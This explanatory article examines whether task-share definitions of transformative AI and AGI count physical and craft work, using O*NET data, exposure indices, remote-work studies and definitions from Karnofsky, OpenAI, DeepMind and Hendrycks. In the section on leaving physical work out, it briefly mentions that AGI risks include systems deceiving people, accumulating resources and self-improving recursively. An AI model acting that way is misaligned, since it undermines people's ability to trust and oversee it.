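# How task-share definitions of transformative AI count physical and craft work

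## Task shares, occupations and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can measure such a change before it happens, so many forecasters instead use the fraction of human work that machines could take over. A task-share definition places the milestone at the point where AI can do, or does, a stated fraction of the tasks people now do for a living, such as "most" or 90%. Physical work makes these definitions harder to check against occupational data than they seem. An electrician pulling cable through a wall does work as economically valuable as much of an accountant's, but software cannot do it without a robot, so whether a definition counts such work can change whether AI meets it.

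### Why forecasters count tasks

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky used "transformative AI" for future AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes this term, which describes effects, from "artificial general intelligence", which refers to what a system can do.

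The definition is meant to describe a very large change. Open Philanthropy later published a note saying that most people who came across the definition thought it meant something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. The note charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on them the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

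A definition in terms of effects is hard to forecast with. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, compared four published definitions and found all of them too broad for the purpose. One spoke of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. Karnofsky's historical comparison is more specific, but they still found it far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to precipitate a change of that size, or how it would do so. (They also split the term in two: "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity, "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Only the second matches Karnofsky's usage.)

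The fourth definition in their comparison, an early task-share definition from previous work by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, requires AI to replace humans for a large portion (50%) of economically useful work. Elsewhere in the paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention 50%, 90% and 99% of economically feasible tasks as possible thresholds for a "broadly capable system". Task-share definitions are appealing because a person can list tasks, judge each one, and add up the results.

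The drawback is that a task share measures AI's capability but stands in for its effect, and either can be large without the other. Karnofsky's examples included AI systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, which a task share would pick up, and AI systems that speed up some other transformative technology by making major contributions to science, which it might miss. A system of the second kind could set off the transition while people still did most of the world's tasks. Conversely, AI might become able to do most tasks but change rather little for years because firms had not yet put it to work.

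### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Counting tasks makes sense only if an occupation is a bundle of separate activities and a new technology takes over some of them but not others. The economist David Autor and colleagues formalized this view of work for computers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) summarizes their work as showing that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in non-routine analytical and interpersonal ones.

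Machines therefore tend to automate parts of a job before all of it. Suppose software drafts an electrician's cost estimates, orders the supplies and keeps the books, while the electrician still spends the day installing wiring. The number of abolished occupations would not change, but the number of automated tasks would rise by several. Forecasters prefer to count tasks because this captures partial automation. Nearly every craft occupation includes some desk work, so the share of automated tasks can rise a long way without any of these occupations disappearing.

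### What O\*NET contains

Nearly everyone who counts tasks uses the list in O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, and O\*NET holds detailed data on 923 of them. The rest include military occupations and the leftover "All Other" categories.

For each occupation the database gives a set of short task statements, and each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. Studies usually call these occupation-task pairs. Much recent research, including that of Mouchel and colleagues, uses a release with 18,796 of them; the current one, from August 2026, has 18,838 according to O\*NET's *Task Statements*. Workers and occupational experts supply ratings of three kinds, which O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file reports for 911 occupations:

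- importance, meaning how much the task matters to the job;
- relevance, meaning the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job at all;
- frequency, meaning how often they do it.

The first two ratings determine whether a task is core or supplemental. A core task has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0 on a five-point scale (shown as 50 out of 100 on the public website). All other tasks are supplemental.

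The entry for electricians, O\*NET's *Electricians*, has 21 statements, 20 of them core. These seven, shortened or reworded here and there, give the flavor:

| Task statement | Importance (0–100) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components | 83 | Core |
| Keep one's license or identification card up to date | 83 | Core |
| Install ground leads and connect power cables to equipment | 74 | Core |
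| Tell management whether it could be dangerous to keep equipment running | 73 | Core |
| Fasten small metal or plastic boxes to walls | 68 | Core |
| Draw up first sketches or estimate what a job will cost | 68 | Core |
| Provide assistance during emergencies by operating floodlights or generators | 71 | Supplemental |

Some of this work is manual, some is talking and some is paperwork. Keeping a license current has the same importance score as connecting wires, though it surely takes less of an electrician's week. The emergency task is rated more important than several core tasks, so it must have missed the core list on relevance, because too few electricians do it.

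O\*NET describes the worker and the workplace as well as the tasks. It rates each occupation on 52 abilities, including finger dexterity, the ability to make precisely coordinated finger movements to grasp, manipulate or assemble very small objects. Electricians score 69 out of 100 on finger dexterity, the same as their score for understanding spoken language. O\*NET's *Work Context* file has 57 elements covering physical and social working conditions. Of the electricians who responded, 96% said they use their hands continually or almost continually, and 66% said they climb ladders, scaffolds or poles that often. 93% called their job "not at all automated".

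### What O\*NET leaves out

The O\*NET database records how often workers do a task, but not how many hours it takes. Its *Task Categories* file has seven frequency bands, starting with "Yearly or less" and "More than yearly". An electrician, for example, may check a circuit many times a day for a minute each time and dig a trench once a month for two days. Researchers who want time shares therefore have to estimate them, and their methods differ.

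The number of task statements also doesn't track the amount of work. O\*NET has 21 for electricians and 30 for plumbers, partly because it divides plumbers' work more finely. Its list for *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* has one statement for installing fixtures and appliances, another for installing "green" plumbing equipment and a third for installing fixtures that save water or energy.

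The ability and working-condition ratings apply to whole occupations, too. O\*NET reports that electricians need finger dexterity, for example, but doesn't label which of their 21 tasks require it. It also has no established measure of remote work, although its *What's New?* page announced in September 2026 that a future release will expand the working-condition elements from 57 to 81 and include remote work. Anyone who wants to separate desk tasks from physical ones has to classify the tasks themselves.

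Headcounts and wages come from a different source, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment statistics. The occupations in the two sources do not match one to one, and a BLS article on joining them says there is no single right way to do it.

O\*NET describes the jobs of American workers, so a task share computed from it leaves out unpaid work and work in other countries. It includes paid cooks, childcare workers and roofers, but not people who cook for their families, mind their own children or repair their own roofs. Much unpaid work is physical. Countries where more people farm by hand or build with fewer power tools also have a different mix of tasks, and a definition that refers to "human work" without qualification presumably covers them too.

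### Which occupations are crafts

The United States has no official "craft" category. Its Standard Occupational Classification, on which O\*NET bases its own codes, spreads the skilled manual trades across several major groups. Electricians (47-2111) are in group 47, construction and extraction. O\*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 47-2111.00* lists occupations that share tasks with electricians, including avionics technicians and several kinds of electrical repairer in group 49, installation, maintenance and repair. Welders are in a third group, production.

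The international standard, ISCO-08, does have such a category. Its major group 7, "Craft and Related Trades Workers", covers people who use technical and practical skills to build and maintain buildings, form metal, repair machinery, or make food, textiles and wooden goods. In the text World Of Taxonomy reproduces, they work "by hand and by hand-powered and other tools". The group has five sub-groups, numbered 71 to 75 (Open Risk Manual, *Category:ISCO Major Group 7*).

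| Occupation | US major group | ISCO-08 sub-group |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 47 Construction and extraction | 74 Electrical and electronic trades |
| Plumber, carpenter | 47 Construction and extraction | 71 Building trades, excluding electricians |
| Welder | 51 Production | 72 Metal and machinery trades |
| Car mechanic | 49 Installation, maintenance and repair | 72 Metal and machinery trades |
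| Baker | 51 Production | 75 Food processing, woodworking and garment trades |
| Cook | 35 Food preparation and serving | 51 Personal services |

The core of the craft category is skilled manual trades such as electricians, plumbers, carpenters, welders and mechanics. The international standard for classifying occupations also counts bakers as craft workers but not cooks, though both work with their hands in kitchens, and this distinction matters little for judging what machines can do. Physical work is a much broader category that includes cooks, cleaners, nurses, care workers and warehouse staff, and a task-share definition has to deal with all of it. The crafts are a particularly hard case because they combine fine hand work with sites that differ from one job to the next.

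### Exposure

Most numbers that researchers have attached to O\*NET tasks measure exposure, a rating of how far a technology could perform or speed up a task. In the most influential version, from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated a task as exposed if access to a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Mouchel and colleagues keep that test and sort tasks into four classes. E0 means no meaningful exposure. E1 means that a general-purpose AI system could meet the test on its own, E2 that it would need further software or integration with a company's systems, and E3 that it would need to understand images or video. E0 tasks score 0, E1 tasks score 1, and E2 and E3 tasks score a fraction δ, by convention one half. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's estimated share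 of working time.

A hypothetical tradesman spends 70% of his time installing pipe (E0), 20% writing quotations (E1) and 10% on scheduling that would need a link to the firm's own system (E2). With δ at 0.5, his exposure is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. It falls to 0.20 with δ at 0 and rises to 0.30 with δ at 1. No data can settle the value of δ, because it is a choice about how much credit to give a speed-up that depends on software nobody has yet built. That choice also affects results for the whole economy. When Mouchel and colleagues set δ at 0.5, their calibrated index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark, but when they count only direct exposure, it gives more.

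An exposure score differs from a task share. If AI halves the time a task takes, a person still does the rest, whereas a task-share definition usually concerns AI doing the task. Exposure scores also do not predict job losses or measure actual use. Of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to usage data for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only 7.6% showed any measurable use.

Exposure indices have a more basic limitation for craft work. Raters assess exposure to a chatbot that has a browser and office software but no physical sensors or actuators, so mainly physical tasks are rated E0 by definition. A robot that could rewire a house would not change an electrician's score. Exposure indices can help show which tasks are desk work, but a rising index is not evidence that machines are getting closer to doing the other tasks.

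### An AI that does only desk work

A hypothetical AI system could do every desk task in the economy as well as a competent person but no manual work. It could draft an electrician's estimates, plan the wiring layout and answer customers' email, but a person would still have to do the physical work on site. Would this system meet a definition of transformative AI that requires it to do "most tasks"?

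An AI that cannot do manual tasks does not meet a 99% threshold, since manual tasks make up far more than 1% of the total on any reasonable count. Whether it meets a 50% threshold depends on whether the definition covers physical work, how one classifies mixed tasks such as finding a fault with a voltmeter, and whether one counts task statements, hours, workers or wages.

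## Checking whether a definition counts physical work

It is often hard to tell whether a desk-only AI would meet a definition, because one-line definitions leave out much of what a person needs to apply them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls these gaps hidden parameters and finds at least three in a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. Five questions cover most of the gaps in definitions that use a share of work.

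1. Which work is in scope: all work, paid work, or only cognitive tasks?
2. What is the share a share of: task statements, jobs, hours, wages or economic value?
3. What is the threshold?
4. Which year's economy supplies the tasks?
5. Must AI be able to do the work, do it for about what a person costs, or actually be doing it?

Words like "cognitive" or "intellectual" usually settle whether a definition counts physical work. But a definition that counts physical work may still not require an AI to do any of it, depending on the threshold. If physical work is a share p of all the work in scope, an AI that does only desk work can do at most 1 − p of the total, so it can pass a threshold T only if T ≤ 1 − p. For example, if p is 40%, an AI that does all the desk work passes a 50% threshold, but to pass a 90% threshold it would also have to do three quarters of the physical work.

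The year a definition uses to weigh tasks matters because automation changes how much people spend on each kind of work. More than half of English workers once worked on farms. Machines now do most of what they did, but nobody would say that tractors do most of today's economically valuable work. Suppose an economy spends $60 on desk work and $40 on physical work, and an AI then does all the desk work for a twentieth of the price. By the old economy's spending, the AI does 60% of the work. If people buy the same amount of desk work as before, they now spend $3 on it, and if they still spend $40 on physical work, the AI's share of the new economy's spending is 7%. If they buy ten times as much desk work, its share is 43%.

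*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes "technical substitutability", the share of tasks AI could in principle perform, from "actual adoption", the share firms hand over after accounting for cost, profit and friction. The two shares can differ widely in craft work. If a robot can wire a socket in a laboratory but costs ten times an electrician's wage, firms have little reason to use it. Even if it became cheap, a licensing law might keep it out of people's houses.

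### Definitions that count physical work

Karnofsky gave a second, more detailed definition of transformative AI alongside the comparison with the industrial revolution. An AI qualifies if it fits any one of three descriptions, one of which is a task share. That description covers systems that can work without help, at roughly the cost of employing people, on the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages". Unusually, this wording answers all five questions, although it offers two bases for the share (jobs and wages). It counts farm laborers, builders and cooks, because its base is the whole world and it isn't limited to desk jobs.

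The "and/or" makes the test easier to pass without doing physical work, because reaching either half of jobs or half of world wages is enough. Desk workers tend to earn more than manual workers, so an AI that does only desk work could conceivably reach half of world wages while still well short of half of jobs.

Karnofsky's other two descriptions don't involve a share of work. One covers AI that can fulfill "all the necessary functions of human scientists", unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other covers technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and drives a transition of that size. The scientist description requires physical work only if developing the technology does. A desk-only AI might therefore fit it if researchers could develop the technology entirely by computation,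 but not if they needed bench work in a laboratory.

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI could become a "revolutionary technology", a class that includes domesticated crops and the steam engine. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, Garfinkel's benchmark for this is "near-complete automation". The phrase doesn't mention physical work, but the threshold is high enough to include it, because automation isn't near-complete while people still build houses and cook meals. The phrase also seems to describe automation that has already happened, which is a harder test than whether AI is able to do the work.

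Two older proposals include physical work without using a share of tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions. One comes from the 1997 article on military technology in which Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence". It refers to systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Much later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues point out that this needs a robot body. The task is demanding even for physical work, because the layout of the kitchen is new each time.

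### Definitions that leave it out

Morris and colleagues' framework excludes physical work. One of its six principles is to focus on cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill, "but not Physical, Tasks". They think most earlier ideas of AGI best match their "Competent AGI" level, a system that performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They judge systems by ability and argue against requiring deployment, because legal and social obstacles would then affect the result.

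That definition requires the AI to reach the 50th percentile of human performance on "most" tasks. The 50% is easy to misread as a share of tasks, and Convergence Analysis contrasts it with Garfinkel's near-complete automation even though the two are on different scales. An AI could estimate costs better than the median electrician but be unable to do any other part of the job.

Google DeepMind has kept the same scope since. Its follow-up framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes the company's short definition of AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

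*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of ability tests. A system must score 100%, by passing everything, to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

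Hendrycks and colleagues measure a share of mental abilities rather than of work, so their definition doesn't depend on any particular year's economy. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. In one of their sample questions, for example, an AI has to choose the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, but it doesn't have to close the suitcase. The ability on their list closest to manual dexterity is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

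The same paper has a separate term for the economic milestone. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people do, which makes human labor economically obsolete. Hendrycks and colleagues state that this includes physical tasks. Having two terms is sensible because a reader who wants to know about electricians can see at once which one to use.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI might go from moderately to extremely capable, also excludes physical work. It tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and measures the time that share takes to rise from 20% to 100%. This is closer to a task share than the DeepMind or Hendrycks definitions are, and it is easy to mistake for a forecast about all work. But cognitive tasks are perhaps half of all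 work, or less, depending on how one classifies and weights the rest.

Some definitions exclude so much that AI met them years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argued that the first large language models were already general, even if they weren't very good.

### Definitions that do not say

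The best-known task-share definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and roofing are economically valuable work, so on a plain reading they count. Morris and colleagues accept in a footnote that the phrase might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because the company shut down its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, because the closure reflects what OpenAI wanted to work on in 2021 and not necessarily what it meant in 2018. Morris and colleagues also place OpenAI's threshold at the "Exceptional" level of their own scale, which covers only non-physical tasks, so they in effect exclude physical work from OpenAI's definition.

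The wording also doesn't specify the year, or whether AI must actually be used for the work or only be able to do it. "Outperform" suggests a test of ability, but Morris and colleagues think that a definition based on economic value implies deployment.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to 2019. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an agreement between the companies used a profit test instead of the Charter's wording, defining AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April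 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

Under a profit test, it doesn't matter whether physical work counts, because a company could presumably earn $100 billion from software alone. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies like the iPhone also generate billions. The expert panel might have had to decide what the contractual definition covered, but the clause apparently ended before any panel had to do so.

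According to Willison, the Charter's wording hasn't changed since at least March 2019. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity but did not define AGI. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

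The evidence for this new era was all desk work. Brockman linked it to computer use, the model's ability to operate software as a person would, in the account of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The examples that Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, lists include formatting a contract, drafting a tax return, laying out a printed circuit board and animating a car transmission. A mechanic still has to install the transmission. (OpenAI's launch materials also left out GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted.)

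People also misquote the threshold. Forlini writes that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can perform *all* economically valuable work, whereas the word in the Charter is *most*. An AI that can't rewire a house would fail the "all" version whatever else it can do, but it could meet the "most" version if it can do enough other work.

Convergence Analysis doesn't say whether physical work counts. It defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", and suggests that this could happen when "AI automates a large fraction of current tasks". It gives no number for "large". The range of 80% to 100% sometimes attributed to it comes from its description of surveys of experts and the public, which often ask when AI will be as good as humans at some such share of tasks. If the threshold were 80% or more, an AI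 that could do only desk work would qualify only if physical work made up at most 20% of tasks.

The table applies the five questions to the main wordings.

| Definition | Share of what | Threshold | Economy of | Ability, cost or use | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages test | Full-time jobs or wages, worldwide | Over 50% | 2016 | Ability, at about human cost | Included |
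| Garfinkel | Work in general | Near-complete | Not stated | Use | Included by implication |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, "Replacement AI" | Tasks | Almost all | Not stated | Better and cheaper than people | Included |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Cognitive tasks | Most | Not stated | Ability | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, "AGI" | Ten cognitive abilities | 100% | Not applicable | Ability | Excluded |
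| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by economic value | 20% to 100% | 2020 | Ability | Excluded |
| OpenAI Charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Not stated | Probably ability | Not stated |
| Convergence Analysis | Current tasks | "A large fraction" | The present | Use | Not stated |

### The case for leaving physical work out

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A surgeon who loses the use of both hands knows as much surgery as before. If a test of intelligence included motor tasks, an AI's score could rise because a manufacturer shipped a better gripper, even if the AI itself had not changed.

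Morris and colleagues think a robot body makes a system more general but shouldn't be a precondition for AGI, partly because physical abilities lag behind other abilities. People use the term partly to mark the point where extreme risks begin, and the risks they list, such as deceiving people, accumulating resources and recursive self-improvement, don't obviously require a body. A definition that required physical work such as roofing could exclude a very dangerous system for years.

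Mind and hardware are harder to separate than this suggests. Deciding how hard to pull a cable that has snagged inside a wall is a control problem, and solving it takes computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning with a language model takes about 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second, while real-time manipulation or navigation by a robot takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The title refers to roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what people find effortless, like walking and grasping, can take far more computation than what they find hard, like mathematics. I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio, because the robot figures include high-fidelity physics simulation, which a robot doesn't necessarily run while it works.

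If even part of that gap is real, a definition that excludes motor skills excludes some intelligence as well as hardware. Morris and colleagues also say that a system may need experience in a body to do well at some cognitive tasks.

Naming the two milestones separately avoids some of this trouble, and robotics researchers have begun to do so. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and robot bodies, and learns new skills without being redesigned for each one.

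### The case against leaving it out

Suppose AI does every desk task for almost nothing, but robots have barely improved. Accountants and programmers have retrained as cooks, carers and electricians, because only people can do that work and customers will pay for it. Most adults still go to work. They would probably disagree that AI can do most human work, since it can't do theirs. Yet every definition in the table that excludes physical work would have been met, in Davidson's case at 100%.

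*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* describes how people could keep doing physical work after AI takes over cognitive work. It extends economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model, in which AI eventually takes over all the work the economy can't do without, wages fall toward the cost of the computing that replaces a worker, and labor's share of income approaches zero. The paper assumes that physical tasks take more computing power to automate than cognitive ones. If they take enough relative to the computing power available, people go on doing them for a long time, or forever if computing power stops growing, and labor keeps a positive share of income. This shows that scarce physical labor is consistent with a growing economy, but it doesn't establish that automating physical work will take that much computing power.

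The scenario makes "AI can do most work" sound wrong, so it is a stronger objection to using these definitions to describe what AI can do than to using them to identify large economic changes. An economy in which half the workforce has had to change occupation within a few years has changed a great deal. Similarly, most people in rich countries now do work that a tractor can't do, yet the mechanization of farming was part of one of the biggest changes in history.

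Whether to count physical work depends on what the definition is for. Someone who wants to know when an AI could run a cyberattack or a research program has little reason to count it. A forecast of wages, or of when people will no longer need to work, can't leave it out, because the remaining jobs would be physical. Transformative AI falls between these cases. An AI that does only desk work might bring about the transition by itself, for example through science, but AI's share of cognitive tasks is poor evidence that the transition has happened.

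### The desk-only AI against each definition

The AI in that scenario, which does every desk task as well as the best people but can't operate a robot, easily meets Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" and reaches 100% of Davidson's cognitive tasks. It should also score at or near 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which evaluates AI with the same theory of cognition as that test, also notes that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to navigate the real world.

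The AI clearly doesn't qualify as "Replacement AI", and it doesn't meet Garfinkel's definition of near-complete automation. It can't work a shift in Marcus's kitchen, though it could write the menu and order the ingredients.

The remaining wordings have intermediate thresholds. Under OpenAI's Charter, the AI passes if "economically valuable work" means cognitive work. If the phrase means all work, the AI passes only if desk work is more than half of the total, by whatever measure one picks. The AI could pass or fail under Convergence Analysis's "large fraction", and it would also have to be in wide use to pass. Karnofsky's wording has a definite threshold and year, but applying its jobs and wages test still requires knowing how much of the world's work in 2016 was physical.

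## Marking which tasks are physical, dexterous or tied to a place

To measure how much of the world's work was physical in 2016, or in any other year, someone has to decide which occupations or tasks count as physical. Researchers have done this for the United States, and their estimates of the share of work that people could do from home range from 13% to almost 50%. Most of them start from the same O\*NET data, so much of the gap comes from how they defined "physical" or "remote".

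### Four properties that "physical" runs together

A task may need a body, human or robotic, to act on things or people. It may need fine control of hands, fingers or tools. It may have to happen at a site that changes from job to job, or in the same room as another person. Craft work often combines these properties, but some tasks have only one or two. Stacking boxes on pallets in a warehouse mainly needs a body. Soldering on an assembly line also needs fine hand control, but it happens at the same bench every day. Digging a cable trench takes little dexterity, but the ground differs from site to site. A bereavement counselor may never touch anything, but many clients want the counselor there in person.

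Marking these properties separately is useful because different things would have to improve before a machine could do the work. Factories have used robot arms at fixed stations for decades. A machine working on a changing site also has to get there, find its way around and cope with whatever earlier workers left inside the walls. The need to be in person may have nothing to do with robotics, because people may simply want a human to do the work.

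The marks should describe what a task requires, whether a person or a machine does it. An accountant needs nimble fingers to type, but software can fill in a tax return without typing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers what their jobs demand in its Occupational Requirements Survey, and the BLS *Respondent Reference Guide* counts keyboarding as fine manipulation. The survey found that more than 99.5% of civilian workers in 2024 had jobs that required fine manipulation, so you can't use that item alone to distinguish a watch repairer from a payroll clerk. It also found that 66.3% of workers needed fine manipulation to use a keyboard, but subtracting them doesn't isolate the trades, because an electrician who wires a building may also type up the invoice.

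O\*NET and the survey both have items that bear on each property.

| Property | O\*NET items | Occupational Requirements Survey items |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a body | General physical activities; handling and moving objects; time spent standing, bending or climbing | Low postures; pushing and pulling; gross manipulation |
| Needs fine hand control | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; arm-hand steadiness | Fine manipulation, including keyboarding |
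| Needs a changing site | Cramped work space; outdoor work; high places; time in a vehicle | Outdoors; driving; high and exposed places |
| Needs to be in person | Physical proximity; face-to-face discussions; dealing with customers | Telework; speaking; working around crowds |

The items are weakest on changing work sites, because no O\*NET item measures whether the site changes. A submarine mechanic, for example, works in a cramped space, but it is the same space every day. The survey's "outdoors" item comes closer, because the BLS definition includes people who move between work sites during the day, though only if they are exposed to the elements on the way.

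The Occupational Requirements Survey gives strong evidence that electricians' work is physical and tied to a place. In 2025, more than 99.5% of electricians had to work in low postures such as crouching or kneeling, they spent 88.7% of the day on their feet, and employers routinely allowed telework for fewer than 0.5%. Like O\*NET's ratings, these figures describe the occupation as a whole rather than its individual tasks.

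### Ruling out whole occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013, was the best-known early attempt to turn such items into a forecast. Frey and Osborne labeled some occupations by hand and used a machine-learning classifier to estimate how automatable the others were, as Eloundou and colleagues recount in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They treated certain O\*NET items as bottlenecks to automation, including finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space, which represented the difficulty of perceiving and manipulating objects. These items were a sensible choice and recognizably cover two of the four properties, but the method gives each occupation a single probability, which can't capture partial automation.

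In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, also classified whole occupations, to find out how much work could continue if people stayed at home. They list 15 conditions based on O\*NET survey answers and count an occupation as impossible to do at home if it meets any one of them. Seven conditions concern the setting, such as working outdoors every day, using email less than once a month, or getting minor burns and cuts at least once a week. The other eight concern activities that respondents rate as very important, including handling objects, operating vehicles, inspecting equipment and working directly with the public.

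Electricians meet at least five of the conditions. O\*NET rates the importance of general physical activities for them at 93 out of 100, handling objects at 82 and inspecting equipment at 80, all above the 75 that corresponds to "very important". Nearly all of them wear protective equipment every day, and 65% report minor burns, cuts or stings daily. Because one condition is enough, the whole occupation scores zero, including the hours electricians spend on quotations and paperwork.

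By this method, 37% of US jobs can be done entirely at home. These jobs account for 46% of wages because they tend to pay more. Dingel and Neiman call the estimate an upper bound, since it counts any occupation that meets none of the 15 conditions, even if working from home would be very awkward. They also separately rated each occupation by hand as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their ratings agreed in about 85% of cases, and averaging them gave 32% of jobs. Both methods put construction, cooking and cleaning occupations at zero.

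The survey-based rule classifies childcare workers, preschool teachers and photographers as able to work from home, and telephone operators and travel agents as unable to. The manual coding reverses all five. Childcare workers seem to pass the survey-based rule because its conditions are good at detecting heavy handling, machinery and hazards, but much worse at detecting that someone has to be in the room. Telephone operators probably fail it because they work directly with the public, even though they do so by phone.

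The method gives much lower figures for poorer countries. Fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done at home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Even the low figures may be too high, because Dingel and Neiman use American descriptions of each occupation. They estimate 14% for Ghana and 21% for Laos, but a study by Fernando Saltiel used surveys of workers in those countries and found roughly 5% and 9%. Karnofsky's jobs and wages test covers the whole world, so an AI that does only desk work would be further from half of all jobs than American figures suggest.

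### Two reasonable indices that diverge

Whether work "can be done at home" also depends on the evidence one accepts. In *The Ability to Work Remotely*, a Federal Reserve note, Langemeier and Tito (2021) compared Dingel and Neiman's rule, which they call "no physical presence", with one by Laura Montenovo and colleagues, which they call "remote communications". The second rule counts an occupation as remote if its workers make heavy use of email, phone and memos.

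In February 2020 the two indices were fairly close, at about 42% and almost 50% of employment, but they had been much further apart in 2003. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the no-physical-presence share was already 35% that year, while the remote-communications share was under 10%.

The two indexes disagree on whether American jobs became slightly or enormously more remote over those 17 years. Email spread to most workplaces, including to people whose work was as physical as ever. A site manager who starts emailing photographs of a foundation counts as more remote on the communications index, though someone still has to pour the concrete. The index based on physical presence is the better guide for a task-share definition, because heavy use of email shows only that some of a job is desk work.

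During the pandemic, hours fell much less in remote occupations than elsewhere. Langemeier and Tito found almost the same pattern with either index, so the pandemic didn't settle which one was right.

The choice of employment data also changes the estimate, though by less. Dingel and Neiman's rule gives 37% with BLS employment counts, 41% with international data on US employment, and 42% in the Federal Reserve note, which uses a household survey. Differences of four or five points between studies may therefore not reflect any difference in concepts.

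Employers also let far fewer people work from home than could do so. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, telework was available to 14.7% of civilian workers in 2025, less than half the 37% whose jobs Dingel and Neiman estimated could be done at home.

### Labeling tasks one at a time

Because task-share definitions count tasks, it makes sense to label tasks directly. Matthew Barnett did this for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as a step toward estimating how much the economy would grow if AI took over remote work. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether a person could do each O\*NET task entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The model labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. Barnett read a small random sample of the labels and thought they looked accurate, which is a light check for a result that later arguments depend on.

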